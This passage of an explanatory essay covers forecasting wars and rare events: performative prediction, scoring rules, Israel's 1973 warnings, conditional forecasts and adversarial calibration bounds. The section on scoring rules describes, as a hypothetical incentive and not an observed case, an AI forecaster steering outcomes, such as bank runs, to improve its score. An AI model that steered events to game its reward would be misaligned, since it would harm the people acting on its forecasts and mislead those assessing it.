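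This is a success for statistical forecasting, and it supports the objection to some extent. Hundreds of groups with different aims carried out these attacks, so changes in one group's plans could partly cancel out changes in another's. A forecast of the total can help a government decide how many hospital beds to keep ready, or help an insurer set a price. It is much less useful for deciding what to guard. Suppose 100 targets each have a 1% yearly risk of attack, and extra guards reduce the risk at ten of them to 0.1% but raise it to 1.1% at the other ninety. The expected total is still one attack a year. A forecast of 1% for every target would be calibrated overall but ten times too high for the guarded ones.

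The total number of attacks may also change. If it doubled and the attacks' sizes followed the same curve, Clauset and Woodard's range would rise from 11–35% to 21–58%. Defences can also change how deadly attacks are. In the example of the stadium and the market, moving the guards tripled the average toll while the number of attacks stayed the same.

The cancelling-out also depends on many separate attackers. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and one government would probably decide alone whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack. If that government changes its mind, there are not hundreds of other decisions to offset the change.

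## Forecasts that change the event they describe

A forecast can change whether an event happens, because the government it warns, the public or the opponent may act on it. Such a forecast is called performative. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it.

Let p be the announced probability of an event and f(p) its probability after people react to the announcement. The announcement doesn't affect the probability of rain, but it may affect the probability of war. If a forecaster announces 20% in many crises and war follows in 10% of them, the forecaster is miscalibrated, even if 20% was correct before anyone reacted. A performative forecast is therefore correct only if it is self-consistent, meaning that f(p) = p.

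### When a correct announcement exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that statistics could not make economic forecasting possible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading or trailing candidate. All three showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

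The proof uses the gap f(p) − p. Since f(p) is a probability, the gap is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, the gap must therefore equal 0 for some p in [0, 1], which means f(p) = p.

The theorem doesn't locate that point. To find it, the forecaster must know f, which means knowing how people would react to announcements nobody has made yet. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

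In the simplest case, a warning deters. Suppose the risk of an attack is 30% without a warning, and falls by two percentage points for every ten points in the announcement, because the defender takes more precautions:

f(p) = 0.30 − 0.20p.

The only self-consistent announcement is 25%, because f falls as p rises. A forecaster who announces 30%, the risk before anyone reacts, will see attacks in 24% of cases.

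A warning can also cause the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts bank runs. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

When two rival states each mobilise if war looks likely, a public forecast can change the probability of war. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% might then all be self-consistent, meaning that announcing any one of them would make it the actual probability. A forecaster who announced 10% in a hundred such crises would see about ten wars, and one who announced 90% would see about ninety. Both would be perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though it would lead to about eighty fewer wars.

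In the third case, the defender always mobilises its army when the announced risk is at least 10%, and mobilising cuts the risk from 30% to 1%. No announcement is correct, because anything below 10% is too low and anything else is too high. In terms of the functions above, f jumps from above p to below it at the threshold. More data would not help, since even a forecaster who knew both sides' plans perfectly would have no correct number to announce.

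The impossibility depends on the threshold being exact. If the chance of mobilisation instead rises evenly from zero at an announced risk of 5% to certainty at 15%, an announcement of 11.4% is self-consistent, because the defender mobilises 64% of the time and the average risk is then 11.4%. Governments rarely follow exact thresholds, so most real cases are probably closer to this one. But a government that tied mobilisation to a published forecast by an automatic rule would bring the impossibility back, unless the forecaster randomised its announcements.

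### Retraining until the forecasts settle

A developer who doesn't know f can still deploy a model, collect data on what happens, retrain the model on those data and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process converges. It calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model back. A model that outputs a single probability is stable in this sense exactly when that probability is self-consistent.

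Retraining works well in the deterrence example. If the system first forecasts a 30% risk, attacks occur in 24% of cases, and retraining changes the forecast to 24%. The risk then rises to 25.2% and falls to 24.96% after the next round, so the forecasts soon settle at 25%.

The general condition for convergence is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the training loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. For a single probability and the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the slope of f must always be between −1 and 1. In the deterrence example, the size of the slope is 0.2, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance.

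If the defender reacts more strongly, retraining can fail to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Let f(p) = 0.30 − 2p, with a minimum of 1%. The self-consistent announcement is 10%, but a system that starts at 11% moves to 8%, 14%, 2% and 26%, then alternates between 1% and 28% indefinitely.

The mobilisation example behaves in much the same way, as does a simpler one from Perdomo and colleagues. When the system forecasts 30%, the army mobilises and attacks occur in 1% of cases. The retrained system forecasts 1%, the army does not mobilise, and attacks occur in 30% of cases. Over many rounds, the average forecast and the average frequency are both 15.5%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal that every forecast was off by 29 percentage points.

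Later work has weakened the conditions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that some part of the outcome, however small, does not depend on the model. Suitably regularised retraining then converges to the direction of this stable signal, however large the model's influence. In a linear model, the direction of the weights determines how the model ranks cases and their size determines how far apart its forecasts are, so the result is more reassuring about discrimination than about calibration. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. A mixture of models can still be stable, however people react.

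All these methods need a fresh set of outcomes for each round. Measuring a 1% risk with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 cases. A lender can get that many from new loans, but invasions are too rare for a defence ministry to do the same.

A stable forecast can also be a bad one. In the bank-run example, retraining leads to a forecast of 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any starting point above it. If a system settles at 90%, runs will occur in 90% of cases, and its data will contain no evidence that a lower forecast would have prevented most of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

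### Scores that reward steering

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if their forecasts can't affect the outcome. For a performative forecast, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the error in the announcement, and the second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is greatest when f(p) is 50%. A rain forecaster can reduce only the first term, but a performative forecaster can also reduce the second by pushing the event closer to certain or impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning.

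In the deterrence example, the correct announcement of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Announcing 28.6% leads the defender to take more precautions, which lowers the risk to 24.3% and the score to 0.1857. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by exaggerating the risk. The exaggeration is small and makes an attack less likely, so this example is less worrying than the bank run.

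| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The Brier score gives the same score to an honest forecast that usually leaves the bank standing and one that usually ruins it. A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. The log score rules out announcing 100% because the penalty is infinite if no run happens, but the announcement that scores best is still about 97%.

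Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness for some f, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring announcement is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast under the Brier rule and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, they designed rules that keep this error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a forecaster would have little reason to be careful over part of the range. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found the same incentive in a different model of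 yes-or-no forecasts, and a simple class of rules that removes it in that model.

These results concern incentives and don't show that any existing AI forecaster steers outcomes. Forecasting systems are usually trained on questions that are already settled, so they have no outcome to influence. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise found that training leads to self-consistent forecasts if it holds the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. The incentive to steer them appears when a developer rewards a system for its scores on live forecasts that people act on, as might happen if a government hired a forecasting company and paid it by results.

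### The warnings of 1973

Israel's experience before the October 1973 war shows how hard it can be to judge a warning after people have acted on it. Egypt wanted to regain the Sinai Peninsula, which it had lost to Israel in 1967. In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that President Anwar Sadat had ordered the Egyptian army to open fire at the end of December. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of an attempt to cross the Suez Canal "close to zero", and Sadat then did not go ahead with the attack.

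New reports in spring 1973 pointed to an attack in mid-May. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a Times of Israel column, describes what followed. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and chief of staff David Elazar prepared the army for war in a redeployment called Blue-White. Zeira objected that the Arab states would not attack because they knew they weren't ready. Shortly afterwards, the Egyptian army stood down.

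Either Egypt had never meant to attack, or the alert had deterred it. May would have been quiet in both cases, so the quiet was no evidence for one explanation over the other. Yet it greatly raised Zeira's standing, and Dayan and Elazar became reluctant to challenge his analyses. A scoring rule would also have favored the lower forecast. Someone who had put the risk at 10% would have received a Brier score of 0.01, and someone who had put it at 60% would have received 0.36, where lower scores are better.

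Both readings were probably wrong. According to the column, Sadat had intended to attack in May but postponed at the request of Syria's president, Hafez Assad, who needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. *Golda Meir* (The Algemeiner, 2020) credits Soviet pressure instead, and *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception*, a scholarly article, also disputes the common view that Israel's measures deterred an attack. Zeira was therefore right about May for the wrong reason, and the outcome could not reveal his mistake, which mattered far more in October.

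In late September, Egypt announced a military exercise along the canal for 1–7 October, and large convoys began arriving there every night. Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources that month, and on 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to warn of a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack. Military intelligence still considered war unlikely because, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* explains, it assumed that Egypt would not attack without long-range fighter planes and Scud missiles. By 5 October, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the country's leaders didn't know this. Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day, but the government didn't call up the reserves until the next morning. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,000 Israelis died in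 the war.

The false lesson of May was only one cause. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* recounts that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed military intelligence's "slavish adherence" to its assumption about Egypt. Zeira had also dismissed the threat before May. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* points out that the discussions that spring ended with a government directive to prepare for war by the end of the summer, so the alert did not simply make Israel complacent. Its clearest effect was to strengthen the authority of Zeira, whose judgement then failed. Deception also contributed. The Algemeiner reports that Egypt and Syria knew how heavily Israel relied on their fear of it, and supplied false information about that fear.

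On the eve of the war, some Israeli officials considered using a forecast of the attack to prevent it. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, had learned of the plan from a source close to Sadat. The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* reports that Zamir's message of 5 October suggested that making the plan public might avert the war. The source put the chance of an attack at 99%, with the other 1% allowing for Sadat to change his mind, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. The next morning, the minister Yigal Allon proposed leaking the plan to the press. Prime minister Golda Meir instead asked the American ambassador to tell Egypt that Israel was ready, as The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* reports. If publicity had stopped the attack, Zamir's warning would have looked like another false alarm.

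### The same record from two different risks

A learned system trained on such records would face the same ambiguity. Suppose one government sees alarming signs in 100 crises and mobilises each time, cutting the risk of attack in each crisis from 30% to 1%, as in the earlier example. About one attack occurs instead of about thirty. A second government also mobilises in 100 crises, but its risk is 1% whether it mobilises or not. Both records show 100 mobilisations and about one attack.

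A system trained on either record would put the risk at 1%. If both governments trusted this figure and stopped mobilising, the first would suffer about thirty attacks in its next 100 crises, while the second would be no worse off. Adding data on when each army mobilised would not help, because neither record includes a crisis in which the army did not mobilise. The 81 years without a surprise nuclear attack have the same limitation. They are evidence about the risk with the deterrents and precautions of those years, but much weaker evidence about the risk without them.

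### A forecast for each response

A forecaster can avoid this problem by announcing a separate probability for each response. In the mobilisation example, these would be a 30% risk if the army stays in barracks and 1% if it mobilises. Both numbers stay correct whatever the government decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that this works if the forecast affects the event only through the response named in the condition. Its example is a Covid-19 forecast that leads to social distancing whenever it exceeds 50%. No single forecast is correct in this case, but separate forecasts with and without distancing can be.

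The requirement is hard to meet when an opponent is involved. If the enemy also reads the forecast and attacks sooner because of it, the forecast affects the risk in a way that the condition doesn't cover. The forecaster would then also have to condition on the enemy's reaction, which is often what the government wants to know.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the conditions comes true. Suppose the risk is 8% without mobilisation and 1% with it, and the government mobilises only if the first figure is at least 10%. An honest forecaster announces 8%, the government does not mobilise, and the expected Brier score is 0.074. A dishonest forecaster announces 12% and the government mobilises, so the false 12% is never tested and only the correct forecast of 1% is scored. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is 0.0099, more than seven times better.

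Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first ties the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker and adds a suitably scaled proper score. Causing a needless mobilisation would then reduce the forecaster's reward. But someone has to put a value on peace, war and mobilisation, and the forecaster has to accept being rewarded partly for luck.

The second remedy removes the unpredictability term, so steering the event towards certainty no longer improves the score. Only (p − f(p))² is left to estimate. If two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ follow the same forecast under the same conditions, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals this on average. A website can easily collect such outcomes by showing the same forecast to many similar users. With wars, a scorer would have to treat two different crises as repetitions of one, which brings back the problem of choosing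 a reference class.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effects of its actions. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones, since a condition may be associated with an outcome without causing it. Suppose ten in every hundred periods are tense. In tense periods the risk of attack is 30% without mobilisation and 5% with it, and in calm periods it is 1%. The government mobilises in nine of the ten tense periods and never in calm ones. Attacks then follow 5% of mobilisations and 1.3% of the periods without one. A government that read these rates as effects would conclude that mobilising nearly quadruples the risk, when it cuts the risk in tense periods to a sixth.

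AI forecasters make it easy to ask many conditional questions, and several companies already offer this as a feature. There is little evidence on how well they answer. Alexander reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. In November 2026, experts Alexander had spoken to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They expected gradual improvement, and a new benchmark was a few months away. The parity that AI forecasters have reached on ordinary questions therefore can't yet be assumed to extend to the conditional forecasts that performativity calls for.

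Causal forecasts are even less well tested. One approach is to ask about every combination of the relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in the government's choice. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The institute is using the strategy game FreeCiv to find out, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This could show whether a system understands cause and effect in the game, but not whether it can predict how a real government would react to a published forecast. The survey of AI forecasting agents by Xu and colleagues lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems for future work to solve.

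### Secrecy, short deadlines and capability

Keeping a forecast secret prevents the public and the opponent from reacting to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. But a secret forecast that reaches the defence minister is only partly private, since the minister may mobilise the army and the enemy may notice. A forecast that nobody acts on avoids the problem completely but is useless as a warning. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the forecaster's record and removes any chance that publicity would deter an attack. However, GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* warns that published predictions can reveal the thresholds at which intervention becomes likely, and an attacker could then stay just below them.

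Another option is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention researchers who limited their Covid-19 forecasts to periods too short for new health measures to change the numbers. Such forecasts are easier to calibrate because people have less time to act on them, but that also makes them less useful. The 99% warning that reached Israel hours before the attack was accurate partly because so little time remained to prevent it.

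Governments can also assess what an opponent is able to do rather than what it intends to do. An army's tanks, bridges and missiles change more slowly than a president's plans and are less affected by published estimates. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* praises Elazar, the chief of staff, for thinking this way on 5 October, when he reinforced the front lines even though Zeira considered war extremely unlikely.

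Israel's intelligence service also paid close attention to capability in 1973, but used it to infer intent. It reasoned that Egypt would not attack because it lacked the aircraft and missiles it needed. Sadat attacked without the aircraft. Estimates of capability can also be wrong. According to INSS, Elazar and Dayan failed to see how much the regular army would struggle to hold the line until the reserves arrived. And a government that looked only at capability would have to keep its reserves mobilised for as long as a neighbour was able to attack, which could be decades, even if no attack came.

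## What mathematics guarantees against an opponent

Most statistical guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones, and an adaptive opponent breaks that assumption. Since the 1980s, statisticians and game theorists have studied how well calibrated a forecaster can be without assuming this. In their model, a forecaster states a probability in each of T rounds, and an opponent decides whether the event happens. The opponent wants the forecasts to be miscalibrated, and may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far.

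For each stated probability p, the gap is the number of times the event happened when the forecast was p, minus p times the number of those forecasts. If a forecaster says 30% a hundred times and the event happens 37 times, the gap is 37 − 30 = 7. The total calibration error is the sum of the gaps' absolute values, and the average error is that total divided by T, the number of forecasts.

### No fixed method works against every opponent

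Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent must expect to be calibrated. Given everything known beforehand, the forecaster expects each error to be zero on average, so the errors should cancel out over many cases. This holds in reality only if the world behaves as the forecaster assumes. In Dawid's example, someone forecasts rain with Laplace's rule of succession, treating the days as independent. If the frequency of rain stabilizes, the forecasts will be calibrated overall. But if rainy days come in clusters, the forecasts will be too low on days that follow rain.

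Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. In Oakes's counterexample, the probability of rain depends on the forecast x:

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above ½.

It then rains 70% of the time after a forecast of 20%, and 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%. No forecast is correct, because f(x) never equals x. This is possible because the rule contains a jump, as it does when the army mobilises at an exact threshold.

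Dawid described an even simpler opponent the same year, who makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, however much the forecaster learns from its mistakes.

A deterministic method always gives the same forecast from the same data, so an opponent with a copy of the program and its inputs can work out the next forecast without spying on the forecaster.

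### Choosing the forecast at random

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can bring the average calibration error arbitrarily close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. They had circulated the result since 1991, but several journals rejected it without review because it "cannot be true", according to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022).

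Hart's own short proof starts with a forecaster that knows the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices the opponent makes. The forecaster could then calculate the probability of the event in each round and announce it, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. Its only errors would come from rounding and chance, and the errors from chance would average out. So for every strategy the opponent might use, the forecaster has a reply that keeps it calibrated.

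The forecaster does not know the opponent's strategy, so it needs one reply that works against every possible strategy. Having a good reply to each strategy does not generally mean that one reply works against all of them, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that it does in a finite game between two players who may randomise. If the forecaster could keep its error below some level against any strategy it knew in advance, then a single randomised strategy keeps the error below that level against every opponent.

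The proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it. Dean Foster published a simple one in 1999, which chooses at random between two neighbouring values. Suppose that forecasts of 30% have so far been followed by ten more events than calibration requires, and forecasts of 31% by ten fewer. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to decide which to announce. The table shows how the total of the two gaps then changes.

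| | Coin chooses 30% | Coin chooses 31% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | +0.70 | −0.69 | +0.005 |
| It does not happen | −0.30 | +0.31 | +0.005 |

If the events that followed some forecast value match it exactly, that value has no gap and the forecaster can use it. Otherwise, because forecasts of 0% can never have too few events and forecasts of 100% can never have too many, there must be two neighbouring values between which the excess turns into a shortfall. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, picking the one with the smaller gap more often. The opponent can then do almost no damage, whether or not the event happens.

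The method does not rely on any knowledge of rain, war or the opponent. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey of related methods, describes them as making predictions by correcting past mistakes rather than through any insight into the future.

### When the number leaks

The guarantee depends on the opponent not knowing the result of the random draw. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent know the probability of each possible forecast, but not which one the forecaster has drawn. In the coin example, an opponent who saw the result could make the event happen after every 30% and prevent it after every 31%. The total of the gaps would then grow by 0.505 per forecast on average, about a hundred times faster than when the draw stays secret.

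This condition is hard to meet when anyone acts on the warning. A government that mobilises its army because of a forecast shows the enemy roughly what the forecast was. Even if the enemy learned nothing, the mobilisation would change the chance of an attack, so the outcome would still depend on the number drawn.

Foster and Hart (2018) show in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that a forecaster can guarantee a weaker property, called smooth calibration, even when everyone sees the forecast before the outcome is settled. Smooth calibration judges nearly equal forecasts together. Suppose it rains on 10 of the 200 days when the forecast is 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days when it is 29.99%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated.

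Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the formal measure. If pₜ is the forecast in round t and yₜ the outcome (1 or 0), the smooth error is the largest possible value of

Σ f(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ),

where f assigns each forecast a weight between −1 and 1 and may not change faster than the forecast does. Neighbouring forecasts therefore get nearly the same weight, and an excess at one can offset a shortfall at the other. The ordinary error lacks this tolerance. If an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% has no error, but adding a tiny, different amount to each forecast puts every round in a group of its own and makes the error enormous.

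Foster and Hart proved that a deterministic method can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent, even one who sees each forecast before acting. Against the opponent who acts whenever the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster only needs to alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The event then happens every second time, and every forecast is close to 50%.

Smooth calibration may be of little use, as the mobilisation example shows. The army mobilises when the announced risk is at least 10%, and mobilising cuts the risk of attack from 30% to 1%. A forecaster can become smoothly calibrated by announcing 10.01% in 69 of every 100 crises and 9.99% in the other 31. On average, about 0.7 attacks follow the higher forecasts and 9.3 follow the lower ones, a total of about ten, which matches the forecasts. But the real risk is 1% when the forecast is 10.01% and 30% when it is 9.99%, so more than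 nine tenths of the attacks come when the army has not mobilised.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) identifies the general problem that the best decision can change abruptly at a threshold, while smooth calibration ignores small differences between forecasts. It suggests adding random noise to each forecast, which restores ordinary calibration but with a larger error. If the forecasts are on average a distance ε from being perfectly calibrated, the resulting error is of the order of √ε, so a distance of 0.0001 can become an error of 0.01, which is ten times the base rate of a 1-in-1,000 event.

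Noise would not help with the mobilisation threshold, because the army would react to the noisy forecast. Attacks would still follow 30% of the forecasts below 10% and 1% of those above it. To help, the noise would have to stay hidden until the outcome was settled, as Foster and Vohra's result also requires. If the army's reaction were instead a fixed, continuous function of the forecast, such as a chance of mobilisation that rose gradually with it, Foster and Hart's method would settle mostly on forecasts that are approximately self-consistent.

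### A billion forecasts for a rare event

Hart's proof also shows how many forecasts are enough to guarantee a given average error. With N evenly spaced forecast values, rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the expected average error after T forecasts, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T). When T = N³, both bounds equal 1/(2N), so the expected average error is at most 1/N. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.1 this way takes a thousand forecasts, and 0.01 takes a million.

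For an event that happens once in a thousand cases, guaranteeing an error of 0.001, equal to the base rate, takes a billion forecasts. At one forecast a day, that would take 2.7 million years. A forecaster who always says zero has the same average error from the start, because the event happens in one of every thousand cases. Reducing the guaranteed error to a tenth of the base rate takes a trillion forecasts.

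Hart's average error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), and for more than two decades nobody found a method with a faster guaranteed rate. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a slightly faster one exists, but did not say how much faster. Dai and Fishelson (October 2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, brought the average error down to about T^(−0.337), a very small gain over Hart's rate.

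Dagan and colleagues also constructed an opponent who forces an average error of at least about T^(−0.456) on every forecaster. This opponent never looks at the forecasts, so hiding them would not help. Ji and Gu proved that the best possible rate for smooth calibration is T^(−1/2). They cite a deterministic method whose forecasts, on any sequence, could be made perfectly calibrated by moving them a total of at most 2√T + 1.

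| Result | Average error | Forecasts for an error of 0.001 | Forecasts for an error of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, enough against any opponent | T^(−1/3) | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Dai and Fishelson, enough against any opponent | T^(−0.337) | 800 million | 740 billion |
| Dagan and colleagues, minimum against the worst opponent | T^(−0.456) | 4 million | 590 million |
| Smooth calibration, enough against any opponent | 2/√T | 4 million | 400 million |

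The second and third rows ignore constant factors that the proofs don't determine, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower. Constants can make a large difference in smooth calibration, where the deterministic method needs four million forecasts to guarantee an average distance of 0.001, but Ji and Gu's proof rules out that distance only for fewer than about 840 forecasts.

Computing the forecasts can also be an obstacle. Dagan and colleagues' faster rate came from an existence proof like Hart's. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, turned it into an algorithm whose running time grows as T^(7/2), ignoring a logarithmic factor. That counts as efficient in theory, but a billion forecasts would take roughly 10³³ steps. Foster's method of choosing between neighbouring values would be the better choice in practice because it takes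 very little computing.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and most sequences are easier. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes an algorithm whose average error is about √(J/T), ignoring logarithmic factors, when the event's underlying rate changes at most J − 1 times. If the rate changed nine times, an error of 0.001 would take around ten million forecasts instead of a billion. If the rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, simple counting would typically estimate it to within 10% after 100,000 cases. But *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) points out that forecasting the average of past outcomes works very well for a stable process but fails completely on arbitrary sequences. Forecasters rarely know in advance which kind of sequence they face, and those who can't rule out an adaptive opponent need far more data.

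A small average error, like a good average score, can also hide large errors on the few forecasts that matter. Researchers have tried to prevent this with multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of several groups, such as questions about war. But the limit on each group's total error depends on T, the total number of forecasts. With two possible outcomes, the limit in Huang and colleagues' theorem grows as T^(2/3), again with logarithmic factors. After a billion forecasts, it is at least roughly a million, so the forecasts could be wrong on every one of a million questions about war without violating the guarantee. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, because the known lower bound for multicalibration grows at the same rate.

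### Tests that ignorance can pass

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Anyone testing a forecaster therefore cannot treat good calibration as proof of knowledge.

Stricter tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that, whatever happens, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that would not reject someone who stated the true probabilities. The argument resembles Hart's. For each process that might generate the outcomes, the true probabilities pass the test. A minimax theorem then provides a single randomized forecasting method that passes for every process. Shmaya later extended this result to practically every test that compares a series of forecasts with a series of outcomes. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys results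 of this type under the name "strategic hypothesis testing".

In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) consider a client who pays an expert for forecasts and fines the expert for failing a test announced in advance. The fine is meant to deter ignorant applicants, but it won't if they are almost certain to pass. The client can then predict the test's result before seeing any data.

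They also constructed a test that an ignorant expert can't reliably pass. The expert must submit a complete theory at the start, giving a probability after every possible history, including those that will never happen. A frozen statistical model could meet this requirement, since anyone can run it on invented data. But if the tester has only a finite list of processes that might be generating the outcomes, an ignorant expert can still choose a theory at random that will almost certainly pass under every process on the list.

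When events are rare, an ignorant forecaster can pass the test without these strategies. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the test tolerates an average error of 0.001, a forecaster who always says zero will usually pass. One who looks up the base rate and repeats it will do better still, as long as the rate doesn't change.

One remedy is to test rival forecasters against each other. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and the other says 10% in the same hundred cases. The first expects one event and the second expects ten, so they can't both be calibrated there, even if each is calibrated overall. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others forecast. An ignorant one can pass only under a set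 of processes that is small in a technical sense. The test works because an ignorant forecaster can correct its own past errors but can't make a better-informed rival agree with it.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on what happens, and looks for terms that only an informed expert would accept. It finds that such terms can exist if the expert can gather more information after signing. For rare catastrophes, though, the payments that separate informed experts from uninformed ones might depend on events that don't occur in their lifetimes.

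The other remedy is to demand discrimination as well as calibration, which rules out the forecaster who repeats the base rate. *Calibeating* (2022), also by Foster and Hart, shows how to make another forecaster's predictions calibrated without losing their discrimination. A simple version tracks how often the event has followed each probability the original forecaster states, and uses that frequency so far as the new forecast. It would gradually correct the exaggerating forecaster from the first section, who said 20% and 1.25% where wars began in 4% and 0.25% of cases. Hart notes that methods of this kind are guaranteed to improve on the original Brier score by the original forecaster's calibration error, on any sequence of outcomes. They still need someone who knows something about the cases to rank them.

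An opponent can make discrimination impossible even for a perfectly informed forecaster. In the example of the stadium and the market, the attackers do best by choosing their target at random, with a 25% chance of picking the stadium. Until they choose, the best forecast for the stadium is 25% every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so a tester who required both would reject a forecaster who knew the attackers' entire plan.

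## From a probability to an alarm

Most people who receive a forecast must decide whether to act on it, for example by evacuating a town, sending mediators or mobilising an army. Acting is worthwhile once the probability passes some threshold, which for a catastrophe can be far below 1%. A forecaster's calibration is hardest to check at such low probabilities.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a harm of size L. A government that takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. One that does not take it loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average if pL is greater than C, which means

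p > C / L.

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, the government should act whenever the probability of harm is above C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the cost of the harm. If the precaution costs $1 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. If the precaution prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold rises to C/(eL), which is 0.2% when e is one half.

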